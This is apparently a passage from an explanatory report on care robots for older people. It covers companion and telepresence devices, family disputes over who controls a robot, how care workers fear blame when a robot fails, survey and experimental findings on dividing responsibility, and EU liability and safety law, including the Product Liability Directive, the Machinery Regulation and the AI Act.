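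Even if 95 out of 100 users find ElliQ helpful, all 95 could still be lonely, just a little less than before. People who gave the device back may not have answered the question. And because ElliQ starts conversations, a count of interactions partly measures how often it speaks. Many users evidently like it, which is worth something. But to test whether it reduces loneliness, an independent trial would have to score people's loneliness before and after they use it, and compare them with similar people still waiting for a device.

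These figures don't cover emergencies. Greg Olsen, director of the Office for the Aging, told Fortune (2023) that the office's average client is an 83-year-old woman with a low income and four to ten chronic conditions. Someone like her may well mention chest pain or a fall to a device she talks to all day, and she may expect the device to do something about it.

Several parties could then have a duty. The company controls how the software responds. The state office chose the device and its recipients, so it has to make sure they understand what ElliQ will and won't do. A relative who has agreed to receive messages should read them. The worst outcome would be for the woman to stop wearing her alarm pendant because she believes ElliQ will call for help, while the company regards ElliQ as only a companion. To check for this, the state could ask users what they think would happen if they fell,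 and publish how many urgent remarks reached a person and how quickly.

Fraunhofer's *Active, Robot-based Communication Platform* describes a German robot, MobiNa, with a clearer chain of responsibility. When an emergency detection system installed in the home notices a fall, the robot drives to the person and contacts a call centre. Staff there talk with the person through the robot's screen and loudspeakers and decide what help to send. The family can find out who was on duty and made that decision. Much can still go wrong earlier, for instance if the detector misses the fall or a closed bathroom door stops the robot, but someone could test for both problems before relying on the system.

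Thalia Porteny, an applied ethicist at Columbia University, told The Star that in the worst case, ElliQ could make people lose interest in their friends and other relationships. Relatives who live far away would find this hard to notice, because when a mother stops complaining of loneliness, the robot seems to be working.

### Dolls and safety in South Korea

South Korea also has a large public programme, which uses companion dolls called Hyodol. As with the Swedish dispensers, if a family relies on a doll as a safeguard, it matters whether someone is monitoring it in the evenings and at weekends and can send help.

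Older Koreans seem to want robots most of all for protection. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on a September 2026 survey by an institute at Kyung Hee University, which covered 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community. Emergencies and safety ranked first. About a third wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed, and 31% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night. The same share wanted a robot that could deal with the effects of cognitive decline, such as a gas tap left on or a person wandering off. The survey covered robots that act physically, so it offers little evidence about whether these people would also enjoy a companion doll.

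Survey respondents were most often concerned that a robot would be hard to use (41%). Another 32% disliked the idea of a robot touching their body, and 30% feared that fewer people would visit them. The health ministry plans to move from pilot projects in homes and facilities to supplying care robots, with public support such as vouchers. Kim Young-sun, the professor who presented the survey, wants training and maintenance arranged alongside this support. Without them, families who receive a voucher would have to provide technical support themselves, unpaid.

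### Relief, guilt and handing over tasks

Relatives often welcome robots that let them visit remotely. *Social Telepresence Robots* reviews experiments with older adults, conducted before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, using robots that carry a video call around a home or care facility. Relatives felt closer to the older person, could make fewer journeys and felt less guilty about not visiting. In some of the studies, older people felt safer and less lonely, and found the robot more engaging than a phone call.

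Feeling less guilty is a real benefit for a daughter who lives abroad and could not have visited anyway. The benefit is more doubtful if she lives 40 minutes away and the robot makes it easier to skip visits. Her mother may prefer three video calls a week to one visit in person, or she may miss having someone who notices the mould in the fridge. Researchers could partly settle whether the robot helps by counting visits before and after it arrives and asking mothers and daughters how they feel about the change.

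In *Mensch, Roboter, KI?*, Zöllner (2025) reports interviews with eight people who were already nursing a relative at home, and presents five scenarios ranging from care provided only by people to care that includes humanoid robots with AI. The interviewees drew on different everyday ethical ideas to judge the use of such machines. Zöllner interprets the scenarios as a partial handover of responsibility to machines and connects them with debates about the gradual diffusion of responsibility. Eight interviewees cannot represent family carers in general.

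In a hypothetical case, a daughter sets up a robot to remind her father to drink water. For the first week, she still counts his glasses. Then she only asks him about it on the phone, and by August she has stopped asking. She never decides to stop watching over him, but during a heatwave nobody knows that he has been ignoring the reminders for days.

The German Ethics Council holds that only persons bear responsibility, so the daughter can hand the reminders to a robot but not her duty to see that her father drinks. That seems right, though it would be harsh to judge her as one would judge a care home. A carer in Sundsvall gets training before loading a dispenser, and a nurse and a manager share the work of checking on the patient. The daughter gets only a helpline number with the robot, which she may have bought because she was exhausted. Makers who sell to people like her should expect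 her attention to fade and design for it, for example by sending her a weekly note of how many reminders her father ignored.

Relatives may also have to enter the robot's settings. Hung and colleagues describe a study of two robots, Lizz and Misty, with older people living at home in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Caregivers set the reminders, including those for medicines. A son could type 8 p.m. instead of 8 a.m., just as a nurse could, but he may have no colleague to check the entry.

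In that study, the older people had few ethical concerns. Relatives worried about privacy and data security, while paid carers feared that robots might eventually reduce human contact. Relatives may have had more reason to think about data because they handled the settings. Older people may have cared more about whether the robot was useful, and both groups had hoped for more interactive functions.

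Removing the robot can also undo a family's adjustment. Hung and colleagues name withdrawing the robot, and the dependence it can create, as ethical problems of such projects. If a father has got used to hearing from his daughter through a robot every evening, he loses that routine when the trial ends. The organisers know the end date from the start, so they can tell the family and help them plan another way to keep in touch.

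### Who should command the robot?

An older person may want to switch off a robot that her relatives want to keep on. The European project ACCOMPANY explored this conflict before many such robots existed. *Robots and the Division of Healthcare Responsibilities* (Jenkins and Draper, 2014) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Each group consisted of older people, unpaid carers (relatives or friends), or paid carers. The participants discussed invented cases, so their answers show what they thought was right, not what they would do at home with an actual robot.

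In one case, 75-year-old Louis uses his robot to play poker online and monitor his blood pressure. He falls regularly, usually gets up again and doesn't let the robot alert his family. Recently he lay on the floor for some time, developed a bladder infection and needed more care from his daughters-in-law. The family wants to reprogram the robot to block poker and report his falls.

Paid carers mostly supported Louis's choice to play poker, as long as he had the mental capacity to decide. Some suspected that relatives who wanted to stop him were protecting their inheritance. One French carer compared over-protective families to tyrants, and some paid carers thought they might have to defend older people against such families.

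Some of the older participants were more willing to let the family interfere, pointing out that children have to deal with the consequences if a parent runs up debts or loses the house. On the falls, one saw "a bit of a quid pro quo", since the daughters-in-law already cooked, cleaned and did the laundry. Older people who had cared for a relative were among those most concerned about adding to the family's work. A Dutch paid carer said that nobody could force Louis to accept monitoring, but that his children could tell him they would be unable to look after him without it.

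Most participants in every group either put safety above autonomy or felt torn between them. But the two requests in Louis's case deserve different answers. The family has a weak claim to block the poker site unless Louis is losing more than he can afford, because he enjoys it, it is legal, and he plays with his own money. They have a stronger claim to the fall alert, because it concerns work they already do, and his long wait on the floor made that work harder.

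The robot need not report every fall. Louis can usually get up, and the harm came from the time he spent on the floor. He could agree that the robot alerts someone only if he is still down after, say, ten minutes or doesn't answer when it speaks to him. This would keep most of his falls private and spare his family unnecessary trips. It works only if the robot can tell whether he has got up and if a relative has agreed to answer at night.

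*Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) argues that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. Another long wait on the floor could put Louis in a nursing home, where he would have much less control over his day. The argument is strong when the danger is serious and likely. But almost any risk could shorten someone's time at home, so a determined family could use this argument to ban the poker, the stairs and the whisky. Louis might also prefer two years on his own terms to four under supervision. The argument is safer when the restriction is small and Louis knows about it and can ask for a review.

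Access to the robot's records was another source of tension. Participants saw value in sharing health information from the robot with paid carers, but older people and paid carers were more concerned about sharing it with relatives. Jenkins and Draper point out that withholding it could make relatives feel they rank below the robot, which has information they lack. Relatives may also know much of it already. One unpaid carer remarked that families, too, note down things like how often someone gets out of a chair.

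A robot's records of what happens in the home could also expose carers, for example by showing that a paid carer left early or that a son ignored a nurse's instructions. The records might reveal neglect, which older people should not have to put up with. But a tired son who knows that the robot is recording him may start to avoid the room it is in. In another of the invented cases, a woman called Marie misleads her nurse about how much she moves. A paid carer suggested that Marie and the nurse could look at the robot's printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot report on her. This would include Marie in the discussion, and the same approach would suit relatives.

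Jenkins and Draper also found that genetic relatedness seemed to affect how participants ranked carers when judging who could intervene. If so, Louis's sons might have more say over the robot than their wives, who were doing the extra work. The person who has to come when the robot raises an alarm has a better claim to a say in its alarm settings than someone whose only claim is being related to Louis.

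A Polish survey suggests that older people want both control and protection. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) showed the humanoid robot TIAGo to 48 older people who attended day care and 53 professional caregivers, some still students. Participants spent 60 to 90 minutes with the robot in groups, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

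| Statement | Older people | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The older person should be able to switch it off in certain situations | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| If its owner switches it off, it should come back on by itself after a time | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| It may inform a relative or caregiver about behaviour or health problems | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| It should call a centre in an emergency | 4.9 | 4.8 |
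| Older people are able to manage with the robot | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The older people wanted control of the robot more strongly than the caregivers wanted them to have it. But they were also more in favor than the caregivers of a robot that switches itself back on and reports their problems to others. These answers are compatible if control means setting the rules in advance, including what the robot should do if its owner forgets to turn it on. The older people's low confidence in managing the robot is harder to reconcile with control. An owner who can't find the right menu has little control over the robot, regardless of the contract, and will probably ask a relative to change the settings.

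The survey is a limited guide to family disputes. Tobis and colleagues did not question relatives, and one of the survey's statements groups relatives with caregivers, whom the ACCOMPANY participants carefully distinguished. It is also easier to approve of reporting health problems in general than to let a son know about last night's fall.

Some robots will give relatives more direct control. Paluch (2025), in *Beyond Companionship*, interviewed six Germans aged 63 to 77 about an imagined robotic pet that could carry voice messages, move around the home and convey the actions of a distant relative. The interviewees would accept one only under certain conditions, including human control. But such a pet connects two people, and the one controlling it may not be the one who lives with it. For example, a granddaughter could make it nudge her grandfather's hand while he is asleep.

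The telepresence robots that Hung and colleagues studied in five Canadian care homes had a similar problem. Relatives could start a video call and drive the robot without help from staff, and the residents, who had dementia, didn't have to do anything. This helps residents who can no longer work a phone, but it may also leave them no way to decline a call, for example while they are getting dressed. A robot could announce the caller, wait outside the room for a minute and turn back if the resident says no.

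In a care home, the manager can settle disputes about who may control the robot's camera, receive its alerts or change its settings. In a family, the relative who knows the password may end up deciding. The family could agree on these rules before the robot arrives, and the older person could name someone to decide for her if she later loses the capacity to do so. A public programme that supplies the robot could ask for this agreement before delivery, and a visiting nurse could review it with her once a year, preferably without her children present.

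## Whom nursing assistants in Chengdu expect to be blamed

A care worker, unlike a daughter who sets up a robot for her father, has an employer who can punish her if the robot fails. Fear of blame may affect whether she relies on the robot, reports its faults or keeps checking on residents herself. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants in Chengdu, China, between September and November 2025. Nursing assistants are paid to give direct care but have no nursing licence.

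Only four of the 31 nursing assistants had used a care robot. One had worked with robots that guide people and deliver meals, two with social robots and one with a cleaning robot. Another 12 had seen robots in use, and 15 knew them only from news or social media. The interviews therefore record what workers expect before robots arrive, not how anyone assigned blame after an accident. But the workers know how their managers and residents' families react when something goes wrong.

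The researchers invited 18 facilities, and five agreed to take part. Administrators there helped identify candidates, and the interviews took place on the premises, so workers with grievances may have been left out or may not have spoken freely. None of the seven main questions mentioned blame, so the workers seem to have raised it themselves. But each of the most striking remarks comes from only one person, and An and colleagues warn against using their counts to measure how common a view is.

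### The alarm that never sounds

One nursing assistant asked whether she or the robot would be at fault if the robot detected that a resident was in danger but didn't raise the alarm, and she didn't check in time. She added that "the robot itself cannot take responsibility". That leaves only her to blame, because her question doesn't mention the manager who put the robot in the room or the company that made it.

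Whether a nursing assistant is to blame when a robot misses a fall depends largely on what her manager has told her to do. One assistant said that staff check the rooms every two hours at night, which wakes residents, and hoped that a robot's sensors could do this without disturbing them. If the manager keeps the rounds and an assistant skips one, she is at least partly to blame. If the manager cancels the rounds because of the robot, a resident could lie on the floor until morning even though the assistant followed every instruction. The family should then question the manager and the robot's maker. The home could make the assistant's duties clear in advance by stating in writing whether the rounds continue.

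In her example, the robot had detected the danger, so its log might show that the alarm failed. But the log would help her only if someone saved it and let her see it.

A second assistant, who worked 14 hours a day, asked whether she would have to watch for malfunctions while caring for residents. Another, who looked after seven or eight people, expected managers to assign more residents to each worker once robots arrived, and wondered what would happen to pay. If both concerns prove justified, the worker who has to step in when a robot fails will have more residents to care for and a robot to supervise.

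Trainum, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, found two studies in which staff argued that they, rather than the older residents, should have ultimate control of the robots, mainly for safety. This is compatible with the doubt in Chengdu. A carer may want the power to stop a robot and still object to having to watch it all day, which she could not do while washing someone in another room.

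The assistant who asked about supervision also predicted that families would blame the home, saying that they had entrusted their relative to it and "then you handed them over to a robot". This complaint is about the decision to use a robot at all, so a family could make it even if the robot had worked as designed. The home would be the right target, since it made that decision. The worry for staff is that the home might then pass the blame on to them.

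### Fines and retraining

One assistant said that nursing assistants already get blamed when no robot is involved. She said conflicts are most likely while a new resident is settling in, and that managers mainly blame the nursing assistant because they worry that complaints from families will leave beds empty. When she was new, the facility fined her and the experienced colleague training her before she knew they had broken a rule.

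Fining the trainee is hard to defend, since she could not follow a rule that nobody had explained to her. The colleague may have known the rule, and the manager should have made sure that one of them taught it to her. A robot would bring many new rules at once, such as how to charge it or restart it after a pause. Understandably, the same assistant wanted clear operating procedures before any robot arrived, because having to act on her own judgement without knowing what was right or wrong would be "a major concern".

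Another assistant said that each worker at her facility is responsible for particular residents until they die. Handovers are difficult because colleagues don't know those residents well, and staff rarely take leave except in emergencies. Families always know whom to ask, and the worker knows her residents' habits, which could help her notice a robot's mistake about one of them. But the arrangement also makes her the obvious person to blame, perhaps even for a failure that happened while she was off duty.

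Other assistants had better experiences. One said her facility doesn't punish mistakes "just for the sake of punishment" but talks with staff and trains them not to repeat them. Another said the manager considered everyone's interests fairly. A third described monthly meetings where staff discuss problems in their care work, and thought they could discuss robots there too.

An and colleagues based their description of supportive workplaces on accounts from 12 of the 31 participants, whereas only one person described the fine. Administrators helped recruit participants, which may have skewed that balance. The published quotations don't identify the facilities, so the fine and the retraining could have happened at the same home or at different ones. A home that doesn't punish staff for the sake of punishing them may still fine them. An and colleagues think the fear of blame from families may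 be tied to local conditions, because facilities there are still working out who does what and who is responsible for new technology.

### Nurses in other countries

German nurses briefly raised the same issue. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, held three online focus groups in 2021 with 16 nurses, nine of them from a nursing home. The nurses discussed a planned robot arm, which none of them had used, for turning and holding bedridden patients. One nurse thought that nurses would be liable if the robot caused harm because it was "not controlled properly". This fear is narrower than the one in Chengdu because it concerns a mistake in operating the machine rather than an alarm that fails.

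Another German nurse doubted that anyone could control a voice-operated robot without standing beside it. Some nurses also feared that employers would use the robot's recordings to monitor their work and hold them to account. The recordings could also clear a nurse of blame, so it would matter a great deal who could see them. When the moderators asked which issues were most important, the nurses mentioned safety ten times and the effort of using the robot eight times, but nobody mentioned liability.

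Intensive care nurses quoted in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026) accepted responsibility more readily. One said that if nurses followed an AI's recommendation without questioning it and harmed a patient, "then the fault is ours". That is reasonable for a recommendation, because a trained nurse can check it against the patient's condition and reject it, but a nursing assistant has no such opportunity when an alarm fails to sound. In *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* (2024), 11 nurses were uncertain how roles would be divided and who would be responsible for a robot's errors.

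*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, August 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It surveyed 298 people with professional experience or an affiliation in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking, then rated each robot and could answer open questions about its risks and ethics.

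Several nursing assistants asked who would be responsible if a robot failed. One imagined a robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?" Another said the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer might be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient. Respondents in the United States wrote more often about accountability, safety and foreseeable harm, while those in Mexico and Chile wrote more about human relationships and adapting robots to local conditions. Londoño and colleagues describe these differences as fairly limited.

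Both groups also rated the robots as ethically acceptable, with averages between 5.8 and 6.5 on a seven-point scale. People can evidently approve of a robot and still want to know who will be held responsible for it. Wanting to know this doesn't mean they expect to be blamed themselves, and the survey didn't measure how many respondents did.

### How people divide blame in experiments

In experiments on blame, researchers describe a harmful event and ask participants who is responsible. For *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues gave 2,191 people in 78 countries five invented cases of harm during robotic surgery. For each case, they chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's maker, the hospital or someone else.

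| What happened | Most frequent choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operates remotely through a robot and cuts a major blood vessel | Surgeon | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope malfunctions and gives the surgeon wrong information | Maker | 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a screw although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Maker | 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
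| A robot using a technique it developed cannot manage a complication | Maker | 36.7% |

The telescope is the closest match to the silent alarm, because a person relied on a device for information and the device failed. Seven in ten respondents chose the maker. This may offer the nursing assistant in Chengdu only limited reassurance, because Jamjoom and colleagues told respondents that the robot had malfunctioned, while a family in a care home may know only that their mother fell and nobody came.

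In the last case, 33.4% still chose the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues see the blame on the surgeon as support for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since the robot made the decisions. But the surgeon had referred the patient for the operation, and some respondents may have blamed the surgeon for that. Across all five cases, respondents answered that nobody was responsible only 308 times out of 10,955 (2.8%). The survey didn't list that option, so they had to select "another party" and write it in.

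It is unclear whether health workers judge their own profession more harshly. In this survey, they were slightly more likely than others to blame the surgeon (a correlation of 0.09). In *Robotic surgery* (2024), where the scenario was a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control, medical professionals were more likely to blame the maker, while lay people were more likely to blame the doctor. Overall, 61.8% of respondents blamed the maker.

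Forcing people to choose one party hides how they would divide blame among several. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports separate ratings for each party, though not in a care setting. When the story included the AI's developer, average blame for the human fell from 49.7 to 36.4, while blame for the AI did not change significantly. The drop for the human was only just significant (p = 0.044) and was not reliably different from the change for the AI. If the same effect holds in care homes, a carer may get more blame when nobody at a family meeting mentions the robot's maker.

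A robot colleague may also attract less blame than a human one. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if she had worked with an AI than if she had worked with another human. If a home replaces a night carer's colleague with a monitor, the carer might therefore face more blame as well as more work. The severity of the injury may matter too. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people judged an AI system's user more by how harmful the result seemed, and its developer more by how unfair it seemed. If a carer misses the same alarm on two nights, she might be blamed much more for the night when the resident breaks a hip.

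Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a robot nurse that follows a doctor's orders to medicate a patient by force. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but insisted that it was not the robot. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible.

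Participants in other studies gave a robot some responsibility, though less than a human. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, randomly assigned 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to stories in which a patient at home refuses medicine. Participants rated the human nurse's responsibility for her decision at 4.44 out of 7 and the robot's at 3.30. This was a fairly large effect. Whether the caregiver was a nurse or a robot explained about 12% of the variation in ratings after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared 0.116). *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a group when harm occurred. Results with cars conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers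 more.

Soares and colleagues did not ask about an employer or a maker, so their result can't show who gets the blame that people don't put on the robot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* has a design better suited to that question. Mock jurors divide the fault for harm involving generative AI, first with the AI as one of the parties they can blame and then without it. Researchers could do the same with the silent alarm in Chengdu, varying whether the manager had cancelled the night rounds and whether the family had seen the robot's log. They should ask managers as well as families, since managers decide whether to fine the assistant.

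## Who is liable in law when a care robot causes harm

Participants in experiments on blame seldom said that nobody was responsible, but an injured resident who needs money for treatment must find someone the law requires to pay. Several parties may be liable for the same injury, each on different grounds.

In this invented example, a care home in the European Union buys a newly built lifting robot in February 2027. One night in May, the maker sends it a software update that shortens each lift. The maker also e-mails homes, asking them to try the robot with a test weight first, but the manager doesn't read the e-mail. The next morning a carer fastens the straps around an 84-year-old man and presses the button, as she has learned to do. The robot registers a shift in his weight as contact with the chair and releases him too early. He falls and breaks his hip.

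| Claim against | Ground | What the resident must show | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | Negligence | She took less care than a reasonable carer would, and he fell because of it | She followed her training and had no warning |
| Care home | Liability for its staff | An employee was negligent at work | No employee was negligent |
| Care home | Its own negligence, or breach of the care contract | It left out a reasonable precaution | The precaution would not have prevented the fall |
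| Maker | Defective product | The robot was defective and the defect injured him | Nobody could have discovered the defect |

### The carer and the care home

A person is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person in her position would. If her negligence injures someone, she normally has to compensate them. The carer checked the straps and had heard nothing about an update, so a court would probably find her not negligent. It might decide differently if she had dismissed an error shown on the robot's screen.

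In most countries, an employer must also pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This helps the resident, who would gain little from suing someone on a carer's wage. In Germany, however, an employer can escape one form of this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, but a care home remains liable under its contract with the resident for harm its staff negligently cause.

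The home may still be liable even though the carer was not at fault, because the manager, who is also an employee, left a safety notice unread. The resident would have to show that reading it would have prevented the fall. If the robot fails only when a living person shifts in the straps, a test with a sandbag might have missed the fault, in which case the manager's carelessness would not have caused the fall. The home may also have been negligent as an organisation, for example if it had given nobody the job of reading such notices.

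### A defective robot

The resident has a stronger claim against the maker, because he does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), he must show that the robot was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale.

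The new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The original text covered only products marketed after that date, and the old directive of 1985 was to continue only for those marketed before it, so neither covered a product first marketed on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. The old directive will matter for years because it still governs robots that reached the market earlier. If a maker supplied a robot to a dealer in November 2026, the old rules would probably apply even if the care home bought it the following February.

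The revised directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its robot is liable for the software's defects.

The update could have made the resident's claim much harder. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it marketed the product, and this robot worked safely in February. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the maker's control, or from the maker's failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker still has a defence if it supplied the update and the owner never installed it, in which case the injured resident might have to claim against the home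 instead.

The unread e-mail probably doesn't help the maker. If a defect and a third party's failure together cause an injury, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced, although national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the home. A warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. EU legislators also treat some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone that person is responsible for, can reduce what the maker owes.

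These rules would also apply to many of the ordinary failures in Japan and Sweden if they happened with new devices in the EU. If a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, fails to do so, courts must take that failure into account. A bed monitor that misses a fall is a similar product. A device that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection may also be defective. A family could argue that an alarm phone is defective if a carer can silence it by accident in her pocket. But they would still have to link the defect to the injury, which is difficult if the only carer on duty was busy and could not have come in time anyway.

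A maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. A disclaimer like the one for dispensers in Falkenberg therefore could not defeat a patient's claim over a defective product, though it might still apply between the maker and the municipality. A nurse's wrong entry doesn't prove that the dispenser was defective.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. If the carer hurt her back while trying to catch the resident, she could claim too. The home could not use the directive to recover the cost of a replacement robot or the income it lost from an empty room. The directive also does not cover a breach of privacy on its own, so a woman whose companion robot leaked her conversations would need another legal basis for a claim.

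### Access to the robot's log

The resident doesn't know why the robot released him, and the maker has the log and the code. Once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the maker to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand. If the maker refuses to disclose evidence it has been ordered to, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

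The court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The directive's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A lifting robot that drops a man seems close to that, but a monitor that gives no alert all night does not. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its causal role, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

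This helps only with claims about defective products. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A resident who blames the home for having too few carers must therefore rely on national rules of evidence, even though staffing may explain more late responses to alarms than defective sensors do.

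A carer whose manager blames her is in an even weaker position. The directive gives people who claim compensation from the maker a right to the maker's evidence. If she was not injured herself, she cannot use that right to obtain the log that might clear her, so she depends on her employer, her union or national employment law.

### Harm that nobody could have discovered

A maker is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence comes close to Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a maker cannot plead that its own engineers were badly informed. The defence would probably fail in the invented accident, since a few trial lifts with a moving dummy might have exposed the fault.

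A robot that keeps learning is a harder case. Its maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the dangerous behaviour in advance, which is also Matthias's premise. But under the directive's explanatory recitals, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The victim could therefore argue that the defect was the robot's ability to change in dangerous ways, and that the maker knew about this from the start. This is the better argument, though courts have yet to decide how to reconcile the recital with the defence. Member states may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if they can show that the public interest justifies doing so.

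### Who pays in the end

The resident's health insurer would probably pay the hospital first. The insurer can then take over his claim and pursue the maker, because the directive also allows claims by those who have legally acquired the injured person's rights. If a supplier's faulty force sensor contributed to the fall, the supplier may be liable as well, and the resident can demand the full sum from either company. If the maker is based outside the EU, he can claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

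The home's liability insurer becomes involved if the home was negligent or the maker seeks a contribution from the home. It may be unclear whether the policy covers robots, as some Japanese facilities found. The two insurers might then agree, for example, that the maker's insurer will pay 80% and the home's 20%, without asking the carer or the resident what they think happened. If every liable company is insolvent, the resident may receive nothing unless his country has a compensation scheme, which the directive permits but doesn't require.

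### Duties before the accident

Other European rules require makers and users to take steps to prevent accidents. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers powered equipment with moving parts, such as a lifting robot, but not a sensor mat. The maker must assess the machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse and from intended changes in its behaviour over time. The maker must first design hazards out, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. Several remedies in the Japanese casebook relied instead on an extra check by the carer.

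The Machinery Regulation also requires makers to avoid designs that need long periods of concentrated monitoring, which one of the nursing assistants in Chengdu worried about having to do. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as determining when a lift may release someone, the maker must use a stricter assessment procedure that involves an independent body. In a compensation claim, breaking one of the regulation's safety requirements can also lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

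The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. It also binds providers outside the EU that sell there, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Providers, usually the makers, must manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

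The same amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the parts of the Act that these requirements must reflect, all of which concern the system's design or its provider. The list omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. A care home with an AI lifting robot regulated only as machinery may therefore never be required by the AI Act to appoint a trained person to oversee it, although national care or workplace safety law may require one.

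A care home's duties under the AI Act depend on the device's legal category. Medical devices remain under the Act, so if the maker sells the lift as a medical device whose AI counts as high-risk, the home will have a deployer's duties from August 2028. To a carer, that lift may look the same as one certified as a machine. Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition, so a home with a companion robot that infers sadness from a resident's face may have the same duties from December 2027.

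The Act's weaker duty on AI literacy has also changed. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Read literally, the amended Act doesn't apply even this duty to high-risk AI in machinery. Managers may still give every carer an hour of practice with the stop button under these laws.

### What safety standards settle

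ISO 13482, an international standard first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including those that carry or physically assist people. It helps makers deal with hazards such as collisions, instability and unexpected movement. It excludes medical devices, so it may not cover every patient lift. IEC 63310, published in 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that support older people in connected homes.

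Such standards help a court judge what a careful maker would have done. Neither standard specifies how many carers a home needs at night or who must read an e-mail about an update. Meeting a voluntary standard also does not free a maker from liability. The directive provides a defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but a voluntary standard is not normally a legal requirement.

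EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, although the regulation's safety requirements still apply. Even an emergency stop can be difficult to specify. Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that a humanoid robot may fall over when someone presses the emergency stop, and that many have no such button (*机器人出事故谁担责？乌镇峰会聚焦具身智能安全*, November 2026). A lifting robot raises a similar problem, because cutting its power could leave a resident hanging in the air.

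### Japan, the United States and China

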